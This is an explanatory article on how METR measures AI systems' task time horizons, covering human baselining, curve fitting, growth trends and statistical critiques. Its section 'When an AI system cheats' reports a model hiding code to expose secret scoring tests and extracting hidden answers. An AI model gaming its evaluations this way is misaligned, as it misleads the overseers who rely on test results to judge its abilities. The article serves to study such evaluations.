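John Carroll, who had helped to devise the pencil experiment, later concluded that general ability is mainly a matter of level, meaning how hard a problem a person can solve, rather than speed. He analysed 461 sets of test results collected between 1925 and 1987 and arranged abilities in three layers, with general ability at the top, eight broad abilities below it and more than 60 narrow ones at the bottom. Three of the eight broad abilities were kinds of speed.

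The general factor describes how people differ, so it depends on what varies among people. Age, illness and schooling can affect many abilities at once, making them rise and fall together. Genes can do the same, and Sheppard and Vernon report that shared genetic influences account for much of the link between intelligence and mental speed. A mind with a different origin may share none of these influences, so its abilities could combine in ways that are rare or unknown among people.

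Changing the mix of people tested can alter a correlation. When Der and Deary combined their three age groups, the correlation between four-choice reaction time and test score was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Older people were slower and scored lower on average, so differences between the age groups added to the correlation already present within each group. After they allowed for age, the correlation was −0.49.

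Including things other than people can change the pattern much more. A light sensor wired to a switch would beat everyone at the simple reaction test, since human averages rarely fell below 200 milliseconds, but it would score nothing on the intelligence test. A pocket calculator is faster and more accurate at arithmetic than any of the people Carroll studied, but it has no vocabulary. Neither device contradicts the human findings, because they came from samples of humans. To learn whether speed and ability go together in another kind of mind, researchers would have to test many minds of that kind on many tasks.

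## How the time horizon of an AI system is measured

METR has measured the time horizons of more than 30 AI systems, based on how long tasks take people, not how long they take the systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the full procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They chose tasks of many lengths, timed people on them, ran each AI system on each task about eight times, and calculated the human completion time at which the system's success rate falls to 50%. METR has since changed the tasks but kept this basic design.

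### Choosing the tasks

The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three collections:

- SWAA (software atomic actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. In one of them, the test taker has to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a file of commands for a computer. This takes a person about three seconds.
- HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files for a simulation of molecules. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.
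- RE-Bench supplied seven difficult research problems in machine learning, all with a human time of eight hours.

METR added the shortest tasks so that it could measure models from before 2023, which could do little else.

A computer scores every task. Many tasks have only two results, success or failure. Others produce a score, such as how fast a program runs, and METR sets a threshold for success that represents human performance. On HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target that people doing the tasks were also trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

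Some tasks are variations on one another, so a system that can solve one will probably solve the rest. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks in the newer collection but only about 80 families of related tasks. To stop large families from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

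### Timing people

METR measures how long the tasks take humans by paying skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt them. Baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

For the 2025 study, baseliners made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. METR counts only successful attempts towards human time, so it left out almost half of the attempts at longer tasks. An AI system that solves half the long tasks therefore isn't obviously less reliable than the baseliners it is measured against.

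When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 240, or about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits the later steps, which treat going from one hour to two as the same increase in difficulty as going from 10 hours to 20.

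In 2025, METR had no usable human attempts for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long these would take.

Baseliners have little background knowledge of each task, whereas most people at work already know their project, which can make them much faster. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

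A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer, and warns that its human completion times are probably too long for experts who already know the work.

### Running the AI systems

A language model cannot edit files or run programs by itself, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results of each action. METR first tries the model and scaffold together on a small set of practice tasks, to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures caused by the set-up. It then runs them on the main set of tasks. In the version of the test that METR used in early 2026, they made six independent attempts at each task.

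METR checks afterwards whether the token limit was too low. An agent that stays within its limits gets the same score for solving a four-hour task in ten minutes as for solving it in three hours.

A time horizon describes a model running with a particular scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can affect the score. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the original tasks under both. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences were well within the margins of error, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria.

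### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of which attempts succeeded. It fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- t is the human time of the task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2.
- β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

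A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. The formula resembles the Rasch model, with log₂ h as the agent's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty, except that the difficulty is calculated from the time humans take.

The slope is easiest to understand through odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance of success means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by β. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and β is 0.6:

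| Human time | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 80%. The log-odds at 80% are the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Each halving of human time adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so going from 50% to 80% takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings. The agent's 50% time horizon is four hours (240 minutes), so its 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes.

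Real systems show a similar gap. METR's time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which corresponds to a β of about 0.56. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% ones, but that both doubled at almost the same rate. In its note on modelling choices, METR suggested that the 80% figures should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it was very unsure of the size of the correction.

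Many employers would want to know the 99% time horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. In the example, it would be 71 seconds. Measuring it directly would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result, because even a perfect agent can fail a faulty task.

The curve is an approximation. Kwa and colleagues found that it fitted fairly well, but that success rates changed abruptly between tasks that take people less than a minute and longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian have since recalculated time horizons without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

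### What a 50% success rate means for a user

GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of solving every two-hour task, because most of the uncertainty is about which kind of task the user has.

The result of a first attempt at a task can greatly change the estimated chance that a second will succeed. Suppose that GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Its chance of success on the first attempt at a new task is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 50%. If that attempt fails, there is a two-thirds chance that the task is one GPT-5 never solves, and the chance that a second attempt will succeed falls to about 17%. If the first attempt succeeds, the chance for a second rises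 to about 83%.

### From seconds to hours

Kwa and colleagues measured leading models released between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, almost 12 doublings longer. To estimate the trend, they plotted the logarithm of each time horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

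Kwa and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their results by repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the originals. In 95% of the repetitions, the doubling time was between 166 and 240 days. The estimates of individual models' time horizons were much less certain. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend, because a test that happens to include unusually easy tasks will make every model's time horizon too long but may hardly change the rate of growth.

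Kwa and colleagues also looked at how models failed. In 12 of 31 failed attempts, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 kept repeating an action that had not worked. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only two of 32 failed attempts, although it gave up too early in 16. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed at harder tasks, but it fits their view that better recovery from mistakes was one reason for the growth in time horizons.

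METR's time horizon estimates continued to grow during 2025, from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August to 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November (with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December.

### New tasks, new estimates

By the end of 2025, too few of METR's original tasks were beyond the best models' abilities. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

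METR then measured 14 models again. The table gives some of its old and new estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

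The models had not changed between the two tests. METR attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller part to the new testing software. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but older models came out weaker and newer ones stronger, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

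METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing them, and it accepts that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. It still considers the newer collection better.

### The 16-hour ceiling

Within weeks, the larger collection was also close to its limit. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally because there were few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were guesses.

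The range is so wide because METR can locate the 50% point precisely only if the agent fails enough tasks. Suppose for simplicity that all 31 long tasks took people exactly eight hours, and that β is known to be 0.6. An agent that solves 22 of them has an estimated time horizon of 22 hours. If it solves 25, the estimate is 42 hours, and if it solves 28, the estimate is 106 hours, almost five times as long as for 22. In practice, METR also has to estimate β from the same results, which adds uncertainty.

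When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An estimate above 16 hours still shows that a system can do most of the tasks, but not whether its time horizon is closer to 20 hours or to 100.

### When an AI system cheats

Because so few tasks are informative, how a few attempts are treated can decide the result. In June, METR (2026) reported more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its submission to reveal the secret tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

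METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also published the results of two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

A single task shows why the rules can give such different results. Suppose an agent makes six attempts, of which one succeeds honestly, two fail honestly and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR leaves out the cheating attempts, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If the agent cheats on all six attempts, the first rule gives 0%, the second gives no result, and the third gives 100%. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks by leaving out cheating attempts, which helps explain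 why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

When an agent cheats, none of the rules can establish whether it could have solved the task honestly, which is what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure makes the time horizon too short if the agent could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the agent with work it did not do.

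METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also thinks that the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two models with the same skills could therefore get different time horizons because one is more prone to cheat, or because the instructions discourage cheating more in one than in the other.

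### Longer tasks and estimated times

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier collections. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

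The estimates of the doubling time imply very different rates of growth:

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last two rows cover different tasks and models, so they don't show that progress slowed during 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time on the original chart, but the original 2025 study found seven months. Four months is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023.

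Progress has been faster than the original trend implied. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), and their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They noted that the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours and the doubling time remains 3.6 months, a model released a little over seven months later would reach 167 hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra is near 40 hours, though METR measured it on different tasks.

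The longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but it has less direct evidence of how long those tasks take people. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates.

Timing people on such tasks would be expensive. To get three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, METR would need about six attempts if people succeeded half the time, as they did on the longer tasks in 2025. If failures took as long as successes, those six attempts would take 240 hours of skilled work. Thirty such tasks would take 7,200 hours, almost three times the total for all the attempts in the original study.

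Estimating the times is cheaper, but if the estimates are consistently too long or too short, every time horizon will be wrong in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between one baseliner and another would change the earlier time horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a reported time horizon of 40 hours could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

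## Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

A time horizon is informative only if the tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. There are clear exceptions. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, mentions some simple spatial reasoning, which people do very quickly but AI systems can't do, and rote mathematics, where the reverse is true.

METR's calculation also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then be as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the time by ten. METR publishes its results, so outside statisticians can check the assumption.

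### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their first statistical model is

log-odds of success = ability of the system − β × f(log₂ human time)

METR's calculation treats f as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required that it never decrease. All 26 systems share the same f, so f converts human time to difficulty for AI.

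Their second statistical model uses item response theory. It estimates each task's difficulty partly from how long the task takes humans and partly from which systems solved it. A ten-minute task that nearly every system fails therefore counts as harder than other ten-minute tasks. Related tasks share part of their deviation from the difficulty predicted by human time, because a system that solves one will often solve the others.

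The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are, on average, about equally hard for AI. A system that can do most 3-minute tasks needs to improve only a little to do most 30-minute tasks, but much more to get from there to 5-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system with a 15-minute time horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute time horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length.

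A flexible curve will always fit existing data at least as well as a straight line, so they also tested it on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both of their statistical models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those systems were outside METR's original 95% intervals. The straight and bent curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch changes older time-horizon estimates more than recent ones.

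The relationship may not stay straight for longer tasks. The longest task in this analysis takes people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to rule out another flat or unusually steep stretch beyond that. METR's newest tasks are in that range.

### Ability without units of time

Whether an AI system can do a task depends largely on something about the task that human time does not capture. If human time and the system's ability together determined its chance of success, repeated runs at the same task would be like repeated tosses of one coin. At a task with a 50% chance, six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Agreement would be more common across all tasks, because most are far too easy or far too hard for any given system. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs should be unanimous, but 83% were.

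Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each AI system an ability score that has no units of time. When they shifted and stretched these scores to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The scores matched the chart visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons did. METR may therefore have been plotting ability at software tasks and labeling it in minutes and hours.

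They explain that the estimate of a system's ability depends on its results on every task, so one flat stretch of the curve hardly affects it. But converting that ability into a human time depends on the curve's shape at one particular point. If the curve really bends, they think METR's estimates are still valuable as measures of ability but should not be called time horizons.

This supports the trend on METR's chart, because a score that doesn't depend on the conversion to hours also grows. It isn't evidence that the hour figures are right, since Nguyen and Fithian used METR's figures to set the shift and the stretch.

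They suggest five questions for judging the construct validity of a scale like this one:

1. Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that solving them shows the kind of capability we care about?
2. Is one number for difficulty and one for ability enough to describe who solves what?
3. Does human time have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and captures what we want, and do testers measure it well?
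4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI? (They call this predictiveness.)
5. Does the same multiplication of human time mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale? (They call this comparability.)

Nguyen and Fithian test only comparability and predictiveness, and assume favourable answers to the other questions. Comparability fails wherever the curve bends. Predictiveness is strong across METR's software tasks as a whole, but weak for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and low in some tests outside software.

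### Errors in the human times

The assumption that testers measure human time well is doubtful. For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid timings. In METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices, Alexander Barry measured the errors by comparing the times of people who had finished the same task, and by comparing estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length. For estimates, 80% were within a factor of four, so a task estimated at 20 hours could well take 5 hours or 80.

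Because of errors like these, Barry expects most of the longest human times to be too long, which would raise the time horizons of the best systems. Suppose ten tasks all actually take eight hours, but METR's figures for them range from 3 to 25. The task marked 25 hours looks like one of the hardest in the collection, and a system that solves it gets credit for a 25-hour task.

Barry tried two corrections. The first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent time horizons by 10–15%. For the second, he added extra random errors to the human times and extrapolated backwards from the changes in the time horizons to estimate what they would be with no errors. With METR's usual curve, this cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. He warned against relying on this figure because he could not rule out any reduction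 from zero to 60%.

ErnestScribbler found in a reanalysis that counting failed human attempts raises time horizons. In the same reanalysis, allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by only 14%.

Consistent errors in the human times change the estimated time horizons but hardly affect the doubling time. If every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, a rise in the time horizon from 1 hour to 16 becomes a rise from 2 hours to 32, which is still four doublings.

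An error in the human times that grows with task length would change the slope of the time-horizon trend. Such an error could arise if stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test and asked METR for the data to check. Suppose the best time horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, or one doubling every four months. If ordinary baseliners would have needed 32 hours for the tasks rated at 16 hours, the real rise is five doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

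### How the curve changes the answer

Time horizons also depend on the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each system's results. The curve predicts almost certain success at trivial tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail at them. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones.

Barry showed how strong this effect can be by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the headline score, the 50% time horizon, fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

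Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR corrected a technical mistake in its calculation that had inflated recent 50% figures by up to 20%. Most of these changes stayed within METR's wide margins of error. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When he left out the tasks whose instructions or solutions are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

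The 80% figures are less reliable, because METR reads them off the same curve. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa points out that a system's 80% time horizon can fall when the system improves at hard tasks, where it succeeds only 20% of the time, because that improvement can flatten the curve.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used item response theory to estimate how much difficulty varies among tasks that take people equally long. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. An "80% time horizon" could therefore mean the length at which AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or one picked at random from all tasks of that length.

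A system's time horizon for a task of average difficulty can differ greatly from its horizon for a random task. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, but half the tasks of that length are harder and it has a 40% chance on each, while the other half are easier and it has a 96% chance on each. Its success rate on a random task of that length is 68%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it. When the chance on a task of average difficulty is 50%, the gains and losses balance. METR's 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes. Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and less than one minute for a random task.

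Kwa and Barry agreed with Moss that what matters is how a system does on a randomly chosen task, but replied that METR's curve already roughly describes this because METR fits it to all the tasks. Barry's analysis gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That is plausible, but a measure that can double or fall more than tenfold under different analyses is a poor guide to whether a system is reliable enough for a job.

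### Whether agents have a half-life

A long task might be harder simply because it offers more chances to fail. Ord, the philosopher who had tested Yudkowsky's measure with strings of digits, proposed in 2025 that each AI agent has a constant chance of failing during every minute that the task would take a person. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

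Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% time horizon is the half-life multiplied by ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.322, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours has an 80% time horizon of about 77 minutes.

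This formula fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number for each agent instead of two. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, all of which must go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant failure rate, that would mean 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

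Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. A smaller k means that it falls during the task, and a larger k means that it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a four-hour time horizon, the three curves give these success rates:

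| Human time | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |

METR's curve and the falling-rate curve are hard to tell apart in this range, but they differ greatly at high success rates. The 99% time horizon is 71 seconds on METR's curve and 12 seconds on the falling-rate curve. Ord reports a larger gap, a factor of 20, for the curves fitted to METR's results. Because both curves fit the data about equally well, he concludes that 99% time horizons are "deeply uncertain".

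### What a success curve cannot settle

The evidence for a falling failure rate may instead reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord had noticed in 2025. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's failure rate stays constant during each task. Its average success rate is 73% at one hour, 36% at eight hours and 25% at 16 hours. The agent loses 27% of its successes over the first hour, but only 30% of those remaining between eight and 16 hours. Its failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all its successes on long tasks are on the easy kind.

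Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. If a system's 80% time horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% time horizon, as in the example with METR's curve (48 minutes against four hours), a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task can produce exactly the same curve, provided that difficulty varies among tasks in a different way in each case. Measuring the curve more accurately would not distinguish these possibilities.

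Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. If the rate rises during a task, the long run should be less likely to succeed than the two short runs are to both succeed.

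Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling failure rates. In the newer collection, failure rates appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading systems, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people.

The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task on its own. METR records only whether a system finishes, so its data usually cannot show whether this is true. Zhao tested the assumption with long calculations in which a computer could check every step. Each began with a one-digit number and two lists of numbers. At every step, the AI system multiplied its last result by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version.

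In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempted 100 such calculations eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when those were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48, even though the steps and numbers were the same. Success rates also fell in three more experiments with new calculations. In one, the success rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96.

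Zhao then gave the systems the longer lists but asked for only the first half of the results. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists, even though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop, and much of the rest appeared when Zhao asked for more steps.

These small models did artificial exercises without tools, and Zhao does not assume that METR's tasks behave the same way. But the results show how human time could understate the difficulty of long tasks for AI. A person would presumably need about twice as long for 48 steps as for 24, whereas the models had twice as many steps and also did worse on the early ones than in the shorter exercise. Testers could check for this in real work by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed points.

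### Steady growth and uncertain hours

If difficulty for AI and human time are closely related, we should be able to estimate human times from AI results. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) does this with results from METR's tasks and several other benchmarks. It estimates each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, then uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. But METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and over such a wide range the overall fit can be strong even if difficulty barely rises with human time in the middle.

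Liu and colleagues checked the conversion on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded human times. The predictions were between half and twice the actual time for 92.3% of the challenges, but accounted for only 45% of the variation. They left out challenges that no AI system had solved, because the difficulty of those challenges could not be estimated reliably. The method therefore works least well for the hardest tasks, which are also the most expensive to time.

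BRIDGE gives a doubling time of about six months, close to the seven months in METR's original study. But it puts the time horizon of the best systems at roughly two hours, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading systems in the comparison, was nearly five hours. These estimates differ by more than a factor of two even though BRIDGE takes its scale from METR's human times.

The growth rate depends on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest human time at which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. This version doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one over the same period. It is the point where the AI's reliability curve crosses the human one, which can move quickly when the two curves have similar slopes. If the human curve is 70% as steep as the AI curve,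 each doubling of the usual time horizon moves the crossing point by more than three doublings.

Past growth is also a weak guide to the future. Moss fitted four patterns of growth to METR's results, including one that eventually levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

The rapid growth of time horizons on these tasks is much harder to dispute. If Barry leaves out the public tasks and corrects for errors in human times, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, released about 27 months earlier, was 3.6 minutes. The time horizon has since grown about 200-fold by the higher figure and 90-fold by the lower one, doubling about every 3.5 or 4.2 months. However, the difference matters to someone deciding whether to give Opus 4.6 an eight-hour task, because it will probably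 succeed if the higher figure is right and probably fail if the lower one is.

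## Whether the results carry over to other work

METR's time horizons come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. Most paid work is in other fields, has vaguer goals and produces results that a person has to judge. Researchers have looked for the same patterns in other benchmarks and in ordinary office tasks, and have tried to measure how much time AI saves people at work.

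### Similar growth at different levels

In July 2025, METR applied its method to tests in other fields, including mathematics, questions about videos, and using a computer by looking at the screen. METR found that time horizons also grew exponentially in these fields, but their lengths differed greatly. Time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, a system with a two-hour time horizon for software would have a time horizon of 72 seconds to three minutes for visual computer use.

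A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both time horizons double every four months, visual computer use will stay about two years behind software. Physical work may be even further behind. In its January note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with two hours or more for software.

For the questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to success. A person may need an hour to watch a film and a few seconds to answer an easy question about it, so the film's length makes the task longer without making it much harder.

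The link between task length and model success can also fail within software. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Thomas Kwa, who describes this in METR's note, still doesn't know why.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

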